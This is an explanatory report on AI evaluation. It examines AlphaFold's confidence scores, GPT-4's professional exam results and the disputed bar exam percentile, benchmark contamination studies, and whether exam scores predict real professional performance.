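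Confidence scores are also more useful for ordinary proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the accuracy estimates supplied with CASP predictions have become more reliable. But Feldman and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 picked the best of its own five candidate structures only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A wrong choice lowered the TM-score by only about 0.01 on average, because the candidates were so similar.

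For fold-switching proteins, high confidence can be misleading. With the most successful method that Chakravarty and colleagues tested, about 30% of all predicted structures matched neither of a protein's known folds, compared with nearly 70% of those with the highest confidence. A confident prediction of one fold is also no reason to think that a protein lacks a second.

To predict what a mutation does, AlphaFold would need to have learned the right rules, and tests so far suggest it hasn't learned them well enough. If it predicts the same structure with and without a mutation, that isn't evidence that the mutation is harmless. When there are only a few mutations, Feldman and colleagues suggest using programs such as ThermoMPNN, which are trained on laboratory measurements of stability.

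Protein design has a similar problem. Programs such as BindCraft repeatedly adjust a sequence to improve the structure that a network like AlphaFold predicts for it. Feldman and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that such programs get no meaningful guidance if the prediction does not change with the sequence. AlphaFold 3's confidence did fall as the mutations accumulated, and its predictions of where chains touch changed quickly. But a confident prediction for an invented sequence does not show that the protein will fold, so designers still have to make the protein and test it.

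Predicting whether a molecule binds at all is a different task from predicting where a known ligand sits. Kim and colleagues tested the first task with molecules that a docking program had selected for three other proteins and that laboratories had then checked. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen binder scores better than a randomly chosen non-binder, so 50% is no better than guessing.

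| Protein | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Docking score | Boltz-2 predicted binding strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 56% | 79% | 84% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 61% | 77% | 68% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 46% | about 71% | about 71% |

A chemist who used AlphaFold's confidence score to choose which molecules to make for the dopamine receptor would have done slightly worse than by picking them at random. The score was never meant to measure binding, however, and the comparison with docking may favour docking because it was used to choose most of the molecules.

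## What did GPT-4 score in its exams, and do the figures hold up?

A language model can attempt any exam that consists of text, whereas AlphaGo can only play Go and AlphaFold can only predict structures. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on more than 30 exams and exam sections, from a sommelier theory test to the American bar exam. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's performance on most of the professional and academic exams as human-level.

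In the main stage of its training, GPT-4 learned to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in passages from web pages and other documents. Training adjusted the network to make the actual next token more probable. In an exam, GPT-4 writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations. In a second stage of training, OpenAI rewarded the model for answers that people preferred, but this hardly affected its exam results. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice sections without the second stage and 74.0% with it.

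### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI used recent official exam papers where these were public, and otherwise bought practice exams. It did not train GPT-4 specifically for them. For most multiple-choice exams, it obtained two papers. It tested different prompts (the text given to the model) on the first, then ran GPT-4 once on the second for the final score. This was sensible because a prompt chosen after many attempts on one paper may suit that paper by luck. The prompt included a few solved questions with explanations, and GPT-4 wrote its own explanation before choosing an answer.

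GPT-4 had one attempt at each written answer. The essays that tested writing quality went to outside contractors with experience of marking such essays. OpenAI graded the other written answers itself, using the official guidelines.

OpenAI then converted the marks to the scales that human candidates know. For the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, it multiplied the share of correct answers by 40 and added 130. GPT-4 got 82.5% of the quantitative questions right, so its score was

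0.825 × 40 + 130 = 163.

Finally, OpenAI looked up the score's percentile, which is roughly the percentage of human candidates who did worse. A score of 163 was at about the 80th percentile. Some percentiles are only ranges. In AP Biology, one of the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take, about 15% of candidates get the top grade of 5. GPT-4 got a 5, which puts it between the 85th and 100th percentiles.

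| Exam | GPT-4's score | GPT-4's percentile | GPT-3.5's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 169/170 | about 99th | about 63rd |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298/400 | about 90th | about 10th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163/180 | about 88th | about 40th |
| AP Biology | 5/5 | 85th–100th | 62nd–85th |
| GRE Writing | 4/6 | about 54th | about 54th |
| AP English Language | 2/5 | 14th–44th | 14th–44th |
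| AP English Literature | 2/5 | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30/150 | 6th–12th | 10th–19th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating of 392 | below 5th | below 5th |

On the AMC 10, GPT-4 got 5 of 25 questions right, which is the average score from guessing, since each question has five options. It got 10 of 25 right on the AMC 12, the version for older students, though with so few questions the difference could be luck. On Codeforces, it had ten attempts at each problem but solved no problems in about half of OpenAI's simulated contests. The closest test to a medical exam was a set of 1,080 self-assessment questions for doctors. GPT-4 got 75% right and GPT-3.5 got 53%, but OpenAI didn't give percentiles comparing these scores with doctors' scores.

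OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the weak results next to the strong ones. However, its summary names only one exam, the bar exam. The report cites no source for the bar exam percentile, although it does for most of the other percentiles.

### The bar exam score

The Uniform Bar Exam takes 12 hours over two days. Half of the 400 points are for multiple-choice questions and half are for writing. The writing consists of six essays on points of law and two longer tasks, called the performance test. In each of these tasks, candidates use a file of documents and a small library of legal sources to draft something like a memo.

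*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024) describes how Katz, Bommarito and colleagues ran the test for OpenAI. They also tested ChatGPT, which then used a version of GPT-3.5.

| Part | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (200 questions) | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays (6) | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Performance test (2 tasks) | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

OpenAI's figure of 298 includes one more point for the multiple-choice part. States set their own pass marks, which range from 260 to 273, so GPT-4's score would pass everywhere that uses the exam.

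GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with an average of 68.0% for students using the examiners' practice software. It did better than the students in five of the seven subjects. Its best subject was contracts, where it scored 88% to their 70%, but in torts, the law of civil wrongs, it scored 65% to their 71%.

Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to find the performance test harder than the essays. Candidates must use only the law in the library provided, even if it contradicts real law, and a model trained on a great deal of real law might cite that instead. GPT-4 mostly avoided this, and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the performance test and the essays. Its worst essay answers included a mistake about who inherits when a trust is invalid and another about the rule against perpetuities, which law students also find hard.

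GPT-4's exam differed slightly from the one people take. The researchers gave it the parts of each written question one at a time, because this produced more detailed answers, and lightly reworded some of the essay questions. Two of the four authors worked for Casetext, which had a commercial interest in a good result because it had just launched a legal assistant powered by GPT-4 (LawNext, 2023). However, the team published GPT-4's answers and the grades, so other lawyers can check them.

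### The 90th percentile of which candidates?

The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. Illinois published percentile charts for its own, similar exam until it adopted the uniform one in July 2019. An early draft of Katz and colleagues' paper said in a footnote that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a recent chart. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reported that it was the February 2019 chart.

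The main sitting of the bar exam is in July, and many people who take it in February failed the previous July. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, reports that 426 of the 710 people who took the February 2021 exam in Illinois were repeating it. On the charts he used, the middle candidate scored about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's percentile is therefore lower when it is compared with July candidates, and lower still when it is compared only with first-time takers or people who passed.

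| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. No chart exists for the other two groups, so Martínez estimated them by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. First-time candidates average 287.6. His percentiles imply a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average, of about 35 points. GPT-4's lead over the average first-time candidate was therefore

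(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.3 standard deviations,

and on a bell curve about 62% of people fall below that point.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, which leaves 69%. Another 31% score between 270 and GPT-4's 298. GPT-4 therefore did better than 31/69, or about 45%, of those who passed. (Martínez's abstract gives 48%, which is the figure in his conversion table for a score of 300.)

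Martínez's estimate for the written half is less reliable. He assumed that everyone who scored below 135 on that half failed the exam, and removed them, but some of them pass because they do well on the multiple-choice half. He admits that the assumption is implausible, but expects the errors for the two halves to cancel out. Adding back people who passed with weak essays seems more likely to raise GPT-4's percentile a little above the 15th.

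Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile figure. They considered it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back.

Neither reason justifies using February candidates. The July chart also predates the pandemic, and it puts the 90th percentile at a score of 320. GPT-4 would reach that percentile among July candidates only if their scores had dropped by more than 20 points since then, or if its average for written answers rose from 4.2 to about 4.9 out of 6. Martínez's argument is stronger, although his percentiles are also estimates. The main text of the published version of Katz and colleagues' paper compares GPT-4's total with the pass marks and gives no overall percentile. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

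### How reliable are the essay grades?

All these percentiles take the score of 298 as correct. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. He did not regrade the written answers, but he objected to how Katz and colleagues had graded them:

- Official graders use detailed guidelines for each question. Two of the authors, a law professor and a practising lawyer, instead compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers that Maryland publishes. Maryland describes these as successful but not necessarily perfect, and does not say what marks they received.
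- Official graders train for the job, and first practise on a shared set of 30 essays until they agree on the marks. The authors did not report any such training.
- The authors knew which answers came from GPT-4.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official grading process, but say they debated each grade and tried to be somewhat strict. They also gave selected answers to other lawyers, whose assessments were at least as favourable. According to Martínez, these lawyers did not know where the answers came from. This helps guard against favouritism, but they presumably lacked the official training too.

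The conversion from grades to points may add another error. The published points appear to be simply proportional to the grades, since 4.2/6 of the 120 essay points is 84. In a real exam, examiners adjust the written scores so that their average and spread match those of the multiple-choice scores. An average of 4.2 might have been worth more or less than 140 out of 200, depending on how other candidates did.

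Small errors matter because so many candidates have similar scores. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer on the written half, its score of 131 would put it at the 31st percentile of July candidates for that half instead of the 48th. He also places it below the 5th percentile of people who passed, but this is a product of his method, because he had already removed everyone below 135.

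Martínez also finds it suspicious that GPT-4 improved so much on the bar exam when it did no better than GPT-3.5 on GRE Writing or either AP English exam. This is weaker evidence than his other points, because those exams test good prose and literary analysis, while a bar essay mainly tests whether someone knows the relevant law and can apply it to the facts. GPT-4 could have become much better at legal questions without improving at prose or literary analysis.

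### Did it pass, and did it match lawyers?

GPT-4 very probably passed. It had 157 points from the multiple-choice half, so it needed 113 of the other 200 to reach 270. Its written answers had to average about 3.4 out of 6, and they received 4.2. Martínez agrees that the grades would have to be wildly wrong to change the result. The written half still matters, because with ChatGPT's marks for it, GPT-4 would have scored 254 and failed in every state.

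The improvement over GPT-3.5 is also real. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022), Katz and Bommarito found that GPT-3.5 got 50.3% of the multiple-choice questions right with the best prompt they tried, when guessing would give 25%. They predicted that a model would pass this part within 18 months, and GPT-4 did so about three months later. OpenAI reported an overall rise from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Martínez's comparison with July candidates ranks both models lower and makes the rise a little smaller, from the 1st percentile to the 68th.

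Among candidates who passed the bar exam, the closest group to lawyers in these data, GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle overall and near the bottom in writing. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that it matched the top tenth of lawyers. OpenAI had compared it only with "test takers", but the publicity that followed often dropped this distinction. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, Illinois Institute of Technology, said the result proved that AI could perform complex legal tasks as well as humans or better.

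Even this comparison is with people taking the exam, most of them new graduates, and not with experienced lawyers. The exam-takers needed only a pass, so they had little reason to aim for a high score. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) quotes Martínez's comparison with a military fitness test that requires a seven-minute mile. A recruit who runs it in just under seven minutes may be able to run much faster. Similarly, many of the people GPT-4 outscored could perhaps have beaten it if the extra points had been worth the work. The scores also don't show how well the exam predicts a lawyer's performance at work.

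GPT-4's score also depended on the prompt. When Martínez simply asked it to answer each multiple-choice question, it got 70.9% right. When he told it that it was taking the bar exam, specified the answer format and included solved examples, it got 79.5%. Among people who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles for the multiple-choice half of the exam. A human candidate's score also varies from day to day, but probably not because of how the instructions are worded.

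*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later study of how to train language models for the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, reports both the original 90th percentile and Martínez's lower, corrected figures. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so neither set of percentiles indicates how a current model would do.

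## Do language models recall exam answers or work them out?

GPT-4's exam scores would be weaker evidence of its ability if its training data included the questions. People post exam papers and worked solutions online, and language models train on a large share of what is online. When training data contains test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination, a model can recall answers that it could not have worked out.

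A model can also benefit from practice without having seen the test itself. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes a hypothetical model that has seen only three school maths problems of a certain kind. It may still have to reason through the next one, but after 10,000 it can fill in a familiar pattern. This kind of practice is legitimate, as it is for students who use past papers, but heavy practice on one type of question makes a score weaker evidence about other types.

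### Searching the training data

A developer can search its own training data for the test questions. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), the developers of GPT-3 and of Google's PaLM did this and mostly found small differences between scores on contaminated and clean sets.

For GPT-4, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each exam question, picked three random 50-character stretches, and flagged the question if any of them appeared in the training data. It then recalculated the exam score without the flagged questions and reported the lower of the two scores. The search flagged no questions in the bar exam but many in some other exams.

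| Multiple-choice section | Questions | Flagged | Correct, flagged questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 100 | 39% | 64.1% | 83.6% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 35% | 71.4% | 88.5% |
| Medical self-assessment | 1,080 | 19% | 73.0% | 75.1% |
| AP English Literature | 55 | 82% | 75.6% | 60.0% |

OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on the results. GPT-4 did much worse on the flagged LSAT questions than on the others, whereas we would expect it to do better if it had memorised them. Leaving them out would have raised its score from 163 to 169.

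However, the flagged questions may have been harder than the others. If so, GPT-4 could have gained several marks from memory on the flagged LSAT questions and still done worse on them. The comparison therefore can't rule out that memory helped.

OpenAI acknowledges that its search can produce false positives and false negatives. It looked only for the questions, so it could flag one whose solution was never online. It could also miss a copy with slightly different wording. The essay *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* calls the method "superficial and sloppy" for this reason.

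A question from GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school maths problems, shows how easily OpenAI's search can miss a near-copy. James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. Without spaces and symbols, the question has 80 characters, which gives 31 stretches of 50 characters. If the training data contained the same problem about Maria, who writes to 5 friends, each of those stretches would include the number or pronoun that had changed, so the search would never find the copy.

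### Questions from after the cutoff

Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's search for exam questions in GPT-4's training data, because the company did not publish that data. They could compare GPT-4's results on questions from before and after September 2021, when the data ended.

Soon after GPT-4's release, the programmer Horace He tried it on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If a problem's age made no difference, the chance that the ten it solved would all be old ones is 1 in 184,756.

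*GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* reports that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy contest problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. A rise in difficulty probably doesn't explain this, since a contest's easy problems are unlikely to become that much harder in a week. When given only a problem's title, GPT-4 even supplied a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

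This shows that GPT-4 could look competent at easy programming problems when it was mostly remembering them. Memorization did not inflate OpenAI's published Codeforces rating, which was based on recent problems and was very low.

*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) found a different result on the JEE Advanced, a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. With the best method tested, GPT-4 scored 0.338 on the 2023 exam, which it could not have seen, and 0.396 on the older ones. Some of the older exams were easier, which may explain part of the small gap. GPT-4 evidently relied on memory much more in some kinds of test than in others, so He's result is not a reason to dismiss all its exam scores.

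### Newly written questions

Researchers can write their own tests instead of waiting for new exams. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8k, without help from any language model.

A lower score on GSM1k would mean little if its problems were harder, so the researchers gave both sets to people. Fourteen of them solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models that predate GSM8k, and so could not have trained on it, also did about equally well on both sets.

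Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Models that gave higher probability to the text of GSM8k questions tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised the questions. But even these models could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped 6% and still solved over half of GSM1k.

The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, showed little or no drop. Their developers may have been more careful to keep the test out of the training data, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to have protected only its largest model from contamination.

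GSM1k can detect memorised answers, but not the benefit of practice on the same type of problem. OpenAI deliberately included some of GSM8k's training questions in GPT-4's training data, and that practice would presumably have helped with GSM1k too.

### Altered questions

Another method is to change the details of a question but keep the skill it requires. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions, but the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

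The researchers also found it striking that a model's score could vary by 12 to 15 points between its best and worst sets of 100 problems. Chance explains more of this than they acknowledge. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its best and worst scores on 50 such sets will usually differ by about 18 points. The variation shows that models solved some versions of a problem and failed others, but occasional random errors could produce the same spread.

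Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and a small model from Meta both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. OpenAI's stronger o1-preview also did significantly worse on problems with irrelevant details. Several models still failed after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra detail.

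Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns and could not reason logically. The kiwi mistake looks like pattern matching, since school problems rarely include a number that isn't needed for the answer. But children learn this pattern too, and the study did not test children. Some people would surely also subtract the small kiwis, though probably not after seeing eight worked examples.

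### How large a drop is convincing?

Suppose a model gets 90% on 100 original questions and 80% on 100 altered ones. If it has a fixed chance p of answering each question correctly, the standard error of its score on n questions, which measures how much the score varies by luck, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the two scores, this gives

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 3 points and √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 points.

The standard error of the difference is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. The 10-point drop is therefore two standard errors, and luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20.

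That calculation treats the two sets as unrelated. When the altered questions are versions of the original ones, researchers can count only the questions whose result changed. If ten went from right to wrong and none went the other way, a result that lopsided would occur by luck about 0.2% of the time. If 15 went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the drop is still 10 points, but the chance rises to about 4%. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, is designed to use each question as its own control in this way.

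In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) paired questions from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice medical questions, with altered versions. In each altered version, "None of the other answers" replaced the correct option and so became the right answer. After a clinician checked the changes, 68 of the original 100 questions were usable.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop |
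|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost between 26 and 37 points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini lost the least. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before answering. Even DeepSeek-R1's drop of six questions was statistically significant in the paired test.

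Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have been unaffected, because the medicine had not changed. But the change made the task itself harder. A medical question often asks for the best of the options listed, which a candidate can find by comparing them. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns that when "none of the above" is correct, the candidate instead has to judge each option against every answer that is not on the list. Another guide for examiners, *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, includes "none of the above" among the flaws that can stop prepared students from showing what they know.

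Doctors should therefore have taken the altered test as well, but the study had no human participants. If doctors had also lost 10 points, DeepSeek-R1's loss of 9 would not suggest that it relied on memory. A loss of 38 points would still be hard to explain unless doctors found the new format extremely confusing.

### Contamination in newer models

Models from 2026 also seem to have memorised parts of older benchmarks. In one test, the model has to fill in a hidden wrong option in a multiple-choice question. It can't work out the exact wording from the rest of the question, so a match suggests memorisation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced the hidden option far more often for existing benchmarks than for newly generated questions.

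*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used a similar test on 513 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, and flagged an average of 72.5% of them across six models. Most of the models also did worse on reworded versions of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 had the most partial matches, but it reproduced nothing exactly in the stricter version of the test and lost very little accuracy on the reworded questions. A high rate of partial matches therefore doesn't reliably show how much a model's score depends on memory.

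The clearest evidence of recall comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which examined four Chinese base models (models that have had only the main stage of training). The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, sometimes in the original order. It reproduced 80% of GSM8k's test questions and 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, including a spelling mistake in one of the tasks.

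The researchers then recalculated the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5. This method is probably too harsh, because a model might have been able to solve some of the questions it had memorised. It also misses questions memorised in different words. Still, DeepSeek's result shows that a base model can score well without memorising much of the tests.

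*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated a test that compares finished models' scores on original and altered tasks. Other researchers had taken 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changed the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the altered versions. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. With 89 tasks, these drops are at least 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors, respectively. Both models still solved the altered tasks about four-fifths as often as the originals. The altered tasks may have been harder for reasons unrelated to memory, and no programmers tried both versions to check.

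Kimi-K3.1-Pro also produced what appeared to be hidden marking rules. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without saying how high or low each voice could go. When the researchers had the model list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checked. Music textbooks give standard ranges for choirs, so general knowledge might explain this example. But while solving 63 tasks, the model produced apparent hidden rules in nine, compared with one for its predecessor. General knowledge is less likely to explain that increase.

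### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, an Apple team that included several of the GSM-Symbolic researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

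The models solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of discs increased. Near that point they also wrote less working, even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped. The Apple team argued that the models lacked a general ability to reason.

Critics replied that the test was badly designed. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the models had to write out every move, and that the longest solutions would not fit within the output limit. The models could write a short program to print the moves for 15 discs when he asked for that instead. He also noted that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, so the models could not have solved them.

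Lawsen was right about the river-crossing puzzles, but his other points are weaker. At about ten tokens a move, the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes around 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Writing the program doesn't show much reasoning either, because the puzzle is a standard exercise for programming students and many solutions are online.

A better objection is that the Apple team counted a solution as correct only if every move was right. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time:

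| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This model's accuracy would collapse between 8 and 12 discs even though its ability at each move stayed the same. Most people would also lose their place if they had to write down 1,023 moves. The puzzles are good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not carry out long procedures reliably, but someone can understand a procedure and still make mistakes following it.

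### Problems with no published answer

Recall is a poor explanation for success on problems whose solutions are not public. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to at least 97.6% in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved that score.

The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problem set between them and cut it from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so the benchmark is not completely secure from OpenAI's own models. But the corrections could not explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%, and the models could not have recalled the answers from old web pages, because the answers were never on them.

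Unsolved problems are an even stricter test. Epoch has also assembled a set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. The model could not have memorised a solution unless it had already appeared, unnoticed, in an old paper. Solving even two of these problems is therefore stronger evidence of reasoning than a perfect score on a test whose answers are online.

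### How much is memory?

Language models both recall answers and work them out, and the balance depends on the model and the question. GPT-4's apparent ability on easy programming problems was almost all memory. Memorised questions made little difference to the results of the best 2024 models on school arithmetic. The two finished models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* kept about four-fifths of their success when the tasks changed, so at most about a fifth of it depended on the details of the original tasks. The remaining successes may still come partly from practice on similar tasks.

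Memorised questions probably contributed little to GPT-4's bar exam score. OpenAI searched the training data and found none of the exam's questions, and the essay's footnotes suggest that the exam was newly put together. However, the data contained a large amount of law and similar exam questions, which almost certainly helped a lot. A human candidate also relies on memorised law, but has read far less of it and so has to work out more of the answers.

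## Does passing a professional exam predict doing the job?

GPT-4 very probably passed the bar exam, and probably with little help from memorised questions. A person with the same score could get a licence and start taking clients. Licensing boards assume that people who can answer the questions will also do the work competently, but that may not be true of a language model.

Psychologists distinguish between a test's construct validity and its predictive validity. Construct validity is how well the test measures the ability it is said to measure. Predictive validity is how well its scores predict later performance, for example at work. A test can have one without much of the other. A vocabulary quiz might help predict who will become a good lawyer, even though it does not measure knowledge of the law.

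### What a score means for a person

An exam tests only a few of the skills a job needs. The bar exam doesn't test whether a candidate can interview a nervous client, remember next week what the client said, or notice that a deadline is missing from the file. Examiners assume that candidates already have these skills or will learn them at work.

Even for people, exam scores can be a loose guide to how well they will do a job. Suppose that bar exam scores had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 with later ratings of lawyers' work. The scores would then account for 9% to 16% of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation). The rest would come from everything the exam leaves out and from errors in the ratings. If both measures follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.4, a candidate who scores one standard deviation above average on the exam has about a 67% chance of being rated above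 average as a lawyer, compared with 50% for a candidate with an average score.

A study would probably find a weaker link between exam scores and job performance than actually exists, because people who fail the exam do not practise law. Researchers can only compare those who passed, and their scores are closer together.

### Why a model with the same score may do worse

Suppose that an exam score depends 80% on knowledge of the law and 20% on practical judgement, whereas the quality of someone's legal work depends 30% on knowledge and 70% on judgement. Here are two invented candidates:

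| | Knowledge | Judgement | Exam score | Quality of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model | 70 | 20 | 60 | 35 |

The bar exam emphasises knowledge, but it can still predict how well people do the job if those who know more law also tend to have better judgement. A model that learned from a huge amount of text may have much more legal knowledge than judgement. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if the same score reflects the same level of ability in both. The bar exam lacks this between people and the model, so a prediction of the model's work based on data from people would be far too high. For a model with a different mix of skills, the prediction could be too low.

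In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar objection to GPT-4's results. They argue that the bar exam puts too much weight on subject knowledge, which language models are good at, and too little on practical skills, which are harder to test. They also think a model can get by with shallower reasoning than a person needs, because it has seen so many similar questions. It would have less to draw on if a client asked about a court decision from last week.

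Narayanan and Kapoor add that training on old exam questions could make a model look more useful than it is, even if none of those questions appears on the test, because exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work. They wanted researchers to test models on tasks professionals do at work, and to study professionals who use the models.

Alexander quotes Martínez, who had recalculated GPT-4's bar exam percentile, as warning that GPT-4 struggled with the essays compared with practising lawyers, and that such tasks are closer to what lawyers do every day. GPT-4 did just as well on the performance test as on the essays, although that test is arguably closer still to a lawyer's work. But the examiners had put everything it needed into the case file, whereas a lawyer often has to work out what is missing.

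Most other tests of language models also differ from real work. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% took at least some questions from human exams or other existing sources. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

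Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that people take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can handle larger numbers, which are difficult for models.

### Medical knowledge without a doctor's interview

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether these models can help people at home decide what is wrong and what to do about it.

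Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain and randomly assigned each to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

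When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and worse at naming conditions.

Much of the information disappeared during the conversations:

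| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

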